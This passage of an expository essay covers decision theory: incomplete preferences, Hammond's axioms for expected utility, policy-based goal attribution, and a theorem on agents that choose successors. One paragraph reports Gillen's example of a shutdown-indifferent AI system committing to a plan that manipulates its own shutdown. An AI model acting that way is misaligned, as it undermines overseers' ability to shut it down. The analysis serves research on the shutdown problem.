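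He is right about any single tree. The ordering Y, X+, X explains the agent's choice if it ends tree 1 with Y, and the ordering X+, X, Y explains it if it ends with X+. The same holds for trees that involve chance, if there are finitely many outcomes, the agent can randomise and it respects Stochastic Dominance. A hyperplane argument like the one for complete class theorems then gives a utility function that makes the agent's plan optimal and respects all its strict preferences.

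An agent's choices in two trees can reveal the gap. Suppose the agent prefers X+ to X, but chooses Y over X+ in one tree and X over Y in the other. A complete and transitive ordering that explained both choices would rank Y at least as high as X+, and X at least as high as Y. It would then rank X at least as high as X+, which contradicts the agent's preference. We need to know that the agent prefers X+ to X to detect the gap, because an agent indifferent between all three options could make the same two choices.

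Thornley gave a similar example, in which an agent swaps X for Y, swaps Y back for X, and then refuses to swap X for Y+. Gillen replied that an agent that ranks X highest could do this too, since it needn't take the shortest route to X. Gillen's explanation works if the three choices belong to one plan. But if the agent made each choice expecting it to be the last, no complete ordering that ranks Y+ above Y explains all three.

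How long the gap lasts depends on how the agent treats earlier choices. If Thornley's rule covers everything the agent has ever turned down, an agent that once chose Y over X+ will never again choose X over Y. One reader objected that such an agent gradually completes its preferences. Thornley agreed, but said the agent would first need to choose from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

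*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) studies this question formally. It builds on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) for agents whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The agent discards every option it ranks below another, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen adds that, among the plans still acceptable, the agent must avoid any that another such plan strictly dominated earlier. He proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had, provided it knows what will follow each choice. He also extends the proof to uncertainty.

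Petersen denies that choosing a plan completes the agent's preferences. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to walk towards the water. The argument doesn't cover options that the agent never considered. For these, he proves that in a setting without chance events, the agent's choices can fill some gaps in its preferences, but the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many. Some sets of options always remain unranked.

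Critics replied that this only moves the completion to the start. Gillen made the point in a social media debate in September 2024 with the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan, co-author of a paper arguing that AI systems needn't maximise expected utility. He later reproduced the debate on a forum. Gillen said that designers who would be happy with any of several complete orderings could pick one at random themselves. Zhi-Xuan suggested that the agent's preferences might look complete once it has committed to a plan, but that they would then have to rank something other than the histories it originally compared.

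Gillen also described a system that has no preference between shutting down and continuing. It first learns whether it is lucky (90% likely) or unlucky (10%), and it would rather continue when lucky than when unlucky. If it shuts down half the time in either case, it continues lucky with probability 0.45, continues unlucky with probability 0.05, and shuts down with probability 0.5. If it instead always shuts down when unlucky and shuts down 44.4% of the time when lucky, the probability of shutdown is still 0.5, but it continues lucky with probability 0.5 and never continues unlucky.

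Under Stochastic Dominance, the agent must prefer the new plan. But if we compare the plans separately for each piece of news, neither is better, because the agent has no preference between shutting down and continuing in either case. Gillen concluded that the agent would commit itself to the new plan and so manipulate its own shutdown, despite its incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan noted that Thornley had already acknowledged cases like this as a limitation of his proposal.

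## Recovering an ordering from choices alone, 1988 to 2026

Gillen argued that an agent that carries out one good plan behaves just like an agent with a complete ordering. We can go further and assume only facts about what the agent would do, and no preference relation. How much of an ordering these facts determine depends on how many situations they cover.

### Behaviour in every decision tree

The economist Peter Hammond started with the most demanding kind of evidence, a rule for behaviour in every possible decision problem. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988) derives an ordering from such a rule. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) explains a version in which the agent knows all the probabilities.

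The decision problems are finite trees. At a decision node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node nature picks one with known probabilities, and every endpoint has a consequence. The rule specifies which branches are acceptable at each decision node of each tree. It may accept several, but it must accept at least one. Hammond imposes three axioms:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that we can draw with the given consequences.
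- Consistency: at any node, the rule accepts the same branches as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever shape the trees have.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes Savage's story about someone who breaks the third axiom. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio. Choosing the car and radio together is a different decision tree from buying the car first, but both trees end with the same two possible outcomes.

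Because of consequentialism, we can write C(F) for the lotteries the agent may end up with when F is the set of available lotteries. We say the agent weakly prefers p to q if p is in C({p, q}). This relation is complete because C({p, q}) is never empty. Hammond cites Arrow's remark that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist."

The proof of transitivity is longer and uses a tree in which the agent either takes r at once or moves to a second node, where it chooses between p and q. By consequentialism, the lotteries it may end up with are the same as when it chooses from all three together. By consistency, it chooses from {p, q} at the second node as it would if that were the whole problem. So if p is acceptable from all three, it is also acceptable from the pair. If q is acceptable from the pair as well, then q is acceptable from all three. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs.

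Suppose the agent weakly prefers p to q and q to r. At least one of the three must be acceptable when all are available. If r is acceptable, then so is q, and if q is acceptable, then so is p. Therefore p is acceptable when all three are available, and so it is also acceptable from {p, r}.

Independence follows from a tree that starts with a chance node. With probability α the agent reaches a choice between p and q, and otherwise it gets r. The available lotteries are therefore αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. By consistency, the agent accepts p at the decision node exactly when it would accept p from {p, q}. By consequentialism, when it chooses directly between the two mixtures, it must rank them the same way it ranks p and q.

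Someone with Allais's preferences has to violate one of the axioms. Suppose tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, and we first reveal whether the ticket is among the other 34. If it is, this person takes a certain $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the 34 tickets. If they had to choose before the draw, they would take the gamble. Both cases offer the same two lotteries, so this violates consequentialism. They could avoid this by planning to gamble and sticking to the plan after the draw, but that violates consistency, because they would take the certain money if the later choice were the whole problem.

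Hammond describes consistency as almost tautological, since an agent that reaches a node faces only the rest of the tree. He adds in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that even a naive agent that ignores its own changing tastes satisfies consistency. Consequentialism is therefore the axiom that most needs defending.

The three axioms impose no other restrictions, because any complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence generates behaviour consistent with all three, provided that no chance branch has probability zero. Hammond has to exclude zero-probability branches because they would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries. With α = 0, both mixtures above equal r, so independence would make p and q equally good.

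The ordering may still be lexicographic. Suppose a forager maximises its chance of a meal and breaks ties by minimising its chance of poisoning. Let one option give a meal with probability 0.5 + 1/m and poisoning otherwise, and another give a meal with probability 0.5 and hunger otherwise. The forager takes the first option for every m, but in the limit, where the chances of a meal are equal, it takes the second. Hammond's continuity axiom excludes this by requiring that a branch which stays acceptable as the probabilities approach a limit also be acceptable at the limit. With this axiom, the agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

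Hammond also allows nodes where the agent learns something about which world is actual but the probabilities are not known. The three axioms then imply a form of Savage's sure-thing principle. If the behaviour is continuous, the agent ranks consequences the same way in every world, and each world has at least three consequences that differ in rank, then there is a prior that gives every world positive probability, so the policies the agent accepts are admissible. As with Anscombe and Aumann, the prior is unique only if we assume each consequence has the same utility in every world.

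### One policy fits too many goals

Nobody could observe an agent in every possible decision tree. We can more easily imagine knowing a single policy, which already covers many observations. McGregor and two co-authors asked what we could infer about an agent if we knew its complete policy, including what it would do after inputs it never receives.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, explain a policy by attributing an environment and a goal to the agent. The goal is a success signal that the agent cannot observe, and a policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. The attributed environment represents what the agent supposedly believes and may be nothing like the real one. They prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some environment and goal of this kind.

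In their construction, any departure from the policy immediately and permanently makes success impossible. For example, suppose a faulty thermostat heats a room when it is hot and not when it is cold. We can attribute to it an environment that produces hot and cold readings at random. After each step, success occurs with probability 1/2 if the thermostat has followed its policy so far, and never occurs once it has deviated.

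The faulty thermostat is then certain to succeed eventually. Suppose another policy first differs from it at the third step, after some possible sequence of readings. With probability 1/4, the first two chances will both have failed by then, and the other policy can no longer succeed. Every other policy loses some probability of success in this way, so the faulty policy is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar penalty for deviating from a policy.

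We therefore can't infer anything from the policy about how the thermostat "ranks" the alternatives. Suppose the attributed environment produces hot readings 90% of the time. A policy of always heating differs from the faulty one only when the room is cold, and it succeeds with probability 9/11, or about 0.82. Never heating differs whenever the room is hot, and succeeds with probability 1/19, or about 0.05. If hot readings occur 10% of the time instead, these probabilities swap, so the order of the two policies reverses even though the faulty policy is uniquely optimal in both environments.

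A randomised policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that must do equally well if it is optimal. It can still be trivially optimal if success doesn't depend on what the agent does. McGregor and colleagues point out that a randomised policy can be uniquely optimal when the agent's memory is limited. In one puzzle, an absent-minded driver must decide whether to leave a motorway but can't remember whether he has already passed an exit, and his best policy is to randomise.

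Beliefs are also hard to infer from actions. Suppose that only an agent's first success matters. After one step, the agent is in environment X with probability 0.9 and has already succeeded, or is in environment Y with probability 0.1 and has not. It can't tell which. One action would bring a second success in X, and the other a first success in Y, so the agent acts as if it were certain of being in Y. More generally, the beliefs we attribute to an optimal agent can follow Bayes' rule only if we update them as though the agent had not yet succeeded.

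McGregor and colleagues suspect that it is rarely if ever fruitful to explain a real agent by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. But their framework doesn't distinguish such explanations from better ones. They hope that limits on the agent's cognition will eventually provide a way to choose between them.

### Agents that choose their successors

The theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) uses choices from many option sets, including choices about who will act next. It needs three definitions.

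A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action. All scenarios have the same finite set of possible outcomes and the same number of actions, at least two. The agent responds with a probability for each action, and weighting the lotteries by these probabilities gives the overall lottery its behaviour produces. An agent is a consequentialist, in the essay's sense, if the ordered list of lotteries determines its response, so an agent that always takes the first action counts as one.

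A succession setup consists of a leader, several candidates to succeed it, and at least two scenarios with known probabilities. There are as many candidates as actions in a scenario. The leader appoints a candidate, chance picks a scenario independently of the appointment, and the appointed candidate acts in it. Averaging over the scenarios gives one lottery for each candidate, so the leader's own decision is an ordinary scenario with candidates in place of actions.

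A candidate is a valid successor if, in every scenario of the setup, it leads to the same lottery as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever there is a valid successor, the leader's decision leads to the same overall lottery as appointing that successor. The definition places no requirement on the leader when no candidate is valid. It also allows the leader to appoint someone else if the overall lottery is the same.

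According to the theorem, a consequentialist is reflectively stable in setups with any number of scenarios if and only if it maximises expected utility and breaks ties in a particular way.

### Two setups that look the same

Consider a forager that tosses a fair coin whenever one action leads to a meal and the other to hunger. Two succession setups show that it is unstable. In each, the two scenarios are equally likely:

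| | Scenarios | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup 1 | Meal or hunger; meal or hunger | Tosses a coin in both: 50% chance of a meal | Tosses a coin in the first, takes hunger in the second: 25% |
| Setup 2 | Meal or hunger; hunger either way | Takes the meal if there is one: 50% | Tosses a coin if there is a meal: 25% |

The first candidate behaves like the forager in setup 1, and the second does in setup 2. To be stable, the forager must have a 50% chance of a meal in setup 1 and a 25% chance in setup 2. But both setups offer the same list of lotteries, so a consequentialist must respond to both in the same way. If the forager tosses a coin here too, it has a 37.5% chance of a meal in both setups and meets neither requirement.

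The essay's first lemma gives the general argument. Suppose the leader's behaviour leads to the lottery L in one scenario and to M in a second, which may be the same scenario. Suppose also that L + d is available in the first and M − d in the second, where d is a nonzero change in the probabilities.

In setup 1, these two scenarios are equally likely. The first candidate is valid and averages (L + M)/2. The second leads to L and M − d, and averages (L + M − d)/2. In setup 2, a new scenario replaces the second scenario, and every action in it leads to M − d. The first candidate leads to L + d in the remaining scenario, so it averages (L + M)/2. The second candidate is now the valid one and averages (L + M − d)/2.

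The leader again faces the same list but must end up with different lotteries. If there are more than two actions, we can give the remaining ones the same lotteries in both scenarios. So if one scenario leaves room to move from the leader's lottery in some direction, no scenario can leave room to move in the opposite direction. For the coin-tossing forager, L and M are both an even chance of a meal or hunger, and d moves a probability of one half from hunger to a meal.

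A stable agent therefore never mixes two different lotteries, even when it considers them equally good. This is stricter than ordinary expected utility theory. If a forager didn't care whether it got a meal or went hungry, it would lose nothing by appointing either candidate. The change is still a failure under the definition of stability, because the leader must preserve its behaviour as well as the value of the result.

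### From free directions to an ordering

A nonzero vector v is a difference vector if, in some scenario, the leader could have reached its own lottery plus v. The entries of v add up to zero, because any probability added to some outcomes is taken from others.

The second lemma is that the difference vectors form a convex set. Suppose v is available in one scenario and w in another, in a setup where these scenarios occur with probabilities q and 1 − q. A stable leader must get the average of its own two lotteries if a valid successor is available. Another candidate could get v more in the first scenario and w more in the second, so qv + (1 − q)w is a difference vector in the leader's own decision. This vector can't be zero, because v and w would then point in opposite directions.

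Reversing every difference vector gives another convex set, and by the first lemma the two sets don't overlap. As in the proof of the complete class theorem, a hyperplane separates them. It passes through zero because both sets contain arbitrarily short vectors. The hyperplane's normal vector u, chosen to point away from the difference vectors, assigns a number to each outcome. In every scenario, the leader's lottery has the highest expected value of these numbers among the available lotteries, though others may tie with it.

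Only one direction has this property. Suppose there were two, u and u′, each of length 1. Take a lottery L that gives every outcome positive probability, and offer the leader a choice between L + ku and L + ku′, where k > 0 is small enough for both to be lotteries. L + ku is better when ranked by u, because u · u = 1 is larger than u · u′, and L + ku′ is better when ranked by u′ for the same reason. The leader can't prefer each lottery to the other, so u and u′ can't both have the property.

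For example, suppose a meal, hunger and poisoning have utilities of 10, 0 and −40. Subtracting their mean and scaling the resulting vector to length 1 gives the direction (0.53, 0.27, −0.80). Any utility function that differs only in its zero and unit gives the same direction. The author therefore regards the freedom to choose a zero and unit as a by-product of describing a direction with utilities. A constant utility function would give the zero vector, which has no direction, so we can't explain arbitrary behaviour by saying that the agent doesn't care what happens.

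With these utilities, hunger ties with an 80% chance of a meal and a 20% chance of poisoning. The forager still can't choose between them by tossing a coin. To determine which the forager must choose, the essay applies the hyperplane argument again to the difference vectors that lie on the first hyperplane. This gives a second direction, perpendicular to the first, which breaks the tie. If some lotteries remain tied, we can repeat the step until none do.

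The theorem's "expected utility maximisers" are agents that maximise along a unique series of directions, each breaking the ties left by those before it. The series has one direction fewer than there are outcomes. With three outcomes, the forager has two directions, and the second must be (0.62, −0.77, 0.15) or its reverse. If the first direction leaves the gamble and hunger exactly tied, the forager always takes the gamble under (0.62, −0.77, 0.15) and always takes hunger under the reverse.

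Conversely, all such agents are stable. In each scenario, a valid successor gets the highest available score along the first direction, so its average score across scenarios is at least as high as any other candidate's. If another candidate has the same average, it must have the same score in every scenario that can occur, and the same reasoning then applies to the second direction. Candidates that tie along every direction lead to the same lottery. The leader can't do better by randomising between candidates, because that is equivalent to appointing one candidate that mixes their behaviour.

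### What the choices determine

The theorem gives a strict ordering of all lotteries over the outcomes, including lotteries the agent would never choose if it had better options. In a known environment, each policy leads to a lottery, so we also get an ordering of policies. Suppose the mushroom is edible with probability 1/2:

| Policy | Meal | Hunger | Poisoning | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
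| Eat only brown caps | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Never eat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always eat | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −15 |
| Eat only white caps | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −15.5 |

If the forager had only the last two lotteries to choose from, its choice would show how it ranks them, even though it would never follow either policy in practice.

This theorem assumes that the probabilities are already known, and they must be the agent's own. Hammond's theorem with uncertain worlds, by contrast, determines a prior. Suppose we think the mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous, while the forager thinks it is edible with probability 0.9. One action leads to a meal if the mushroom is edible and hunger if it is poisonous, and the other does the reverse. By our probabilities, both actions lead to the same lottery, so swapping them leaves the list unchanged. But the forager's choice moves from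 the first action to the second, so the forager doesn't look like a consequentialist to us, and we can't apply the theorem.

The theorem also requires a finite set of outcomes, because the hyperplane argument works only in finitely many dimensions. It further requires that the agent's behaviour be fixed in every conceivable scenario, which is as demanding as Hammond's requirement that a rule cover every tree.

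Most importantly, a consequentialist must treat the appointment of a successor like any other choice between lotteries. The coin-tossing forager could avoid the contradiction by recognising and appointing the candidate that behaves as it does. It would then get the right lottery in both setups, but it would no longer be a consequentialist, because its response would depend on who the candidates were as well as on their lotteries. So the theorem shows only that other agents can't preserve their behaviour using the list of lotteries alone.

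### What counts as an outcome

A reader of the essay argued that its consequentialism is either trivial or false, depending on how "outcome" is defined. In Jeffrey's theory, an outcome includes the action that led to it, such as climbing a mountain in sunny weather, so an agent that likes climbing counts as a consequentialist. If outcomes are only the effects of actions, many people aren't consequentialists, because they may want to climb for its own sake.

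The author replied that, in the theorem, an outcome is just an element of a finite set, with no meaning attached. Applying the theorem to a real agent requires dividing possible histories into outcomes so that every scenario is possible in principle. If "climb the mountain" is an action and "don't climb it, and the weather is sunny" is an outcome, there must be a scenario in which the action is certain to lead to that outcome. The author took the apparent absurdity of this scenario as a sign that climbing isn't an action. Only something like a signal to the muscles is available in every situation, and most sequences of such signals would leave a person lying at the foot of the mountain, so reaching the top is better treated as an outcome.

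The author conceded that someone may reasonably care about actions themselves, and that the theorem fails in that case. The reader added that a dancer, an excited child or a passenger after a long flight may want to move their legs whatever the result. Even signals to the muscles can matter for their own sake.

Hammond faces the same problem. He answers critics of consequentialism by counting anything that matters ethically as a consequence, even if this makes the doctrine a tautology. He would prefer to debate which consequences are relevant. But the more we count as consequences, the less plausible his assumption that every decision tree is possible. For example, if "hunger after turning down a meal" is a different consequence from ordinary hunger, his domain must include a tree that ends with it even though the agent never had a chance of a meal.

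The essay *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* raises this difficulty for sequential arguments in general. If outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, they may also fix which choices the agent has made, in which case the same outcome can't appear at several points in a tree. The essay suggests considering an agent that cares only about money, for which the necessary lotteries and trees make sense. If a sequence of choices shows that this agent should maximise expected utility, any general decision rule must agree with expected utility in its case.

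Expected utility is then plausibly the simplest general rule that passes this test. This would be an inference to the best explanation, and it assumes that one rule connects beliefs, desires and choices for everyone. It doesn't prove that an agent that cares about fairness or its own actions has an expected utility representation.

### Representing behaviour and deciding what to do

Even if these theorems apply to an agent, they may not help it decide. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026), a forum post, summarises Hammond's theorems. An AI model wrote the summary, and Hammond praised it. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the result only shows that we can represent an agent's behaviour as complete. He wanted to know whether we should have complete preferences in the first place, when we compare our options.

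DiGiovanni quoted a passage that makes the same point about arguments from dominated strategies. These arguments may show that someone must act as if they had a prior and a utility function, but not that they must write down precise probabilities and calculate the best policy. For example, one forager might eat only brown caps because its parents did, and another because it had calculated the expected utilities. If they also made the same choices in every other situation, Hammond's theorem would give them the same ordering.

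Grilo agreed, and posted another AI-written comment about indifference. If the rule accepts both of two options, Hammond's theorem treats them as equally good, but an agent that found them incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way.

That is correct for a single pair, but the difference can show up elsewhere. Thornley's agent prefers X+ to X but has no preference between Y and either of them. Suppose it can take X+ at once or move to a second node with X and Y. It may move on to get Y, and consistency then allows it to take X. But it would not choose X from all three together, so it violates consequentialism. Thornley's rule prevents it from taking X, but only by making the choice at the second node depend on what the agent has turned down, which violates consistency.

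Hammond's axioms therefore exclude both such behaviour and a particular description of it. DiGiovanni's objection concerns what follows for someone still deliberating. If that person can't compare two options, the theorem doesn't determine how they should rank them, and they would first need a reason to accept both consistency and consequentialism.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* tries to connect behaviour with thinking. The paper acknowledges that people rarely choose their own successors, and that their behaviour comes from internal structure that a theorem about behaviour can't describe. But it says that choosing a thought, such as a plan, may resemble appointing a successor. The person keeps the plan in mind, makes an observation they couldn't predict, and then uses both to choose an action, so in choosing the plan they also chose how their future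 self would respond.

The author also lists reasons why the comparison may fail. People don't examine every later possibility before having a thought, and they may prefer some thoughts to others for their own sake. They have to work out the lotteries for themselves and are not yet rational while doing so. Thinking also improves their predictions, so it may not help to treat the probabilities of later observations as independent of what they thought.
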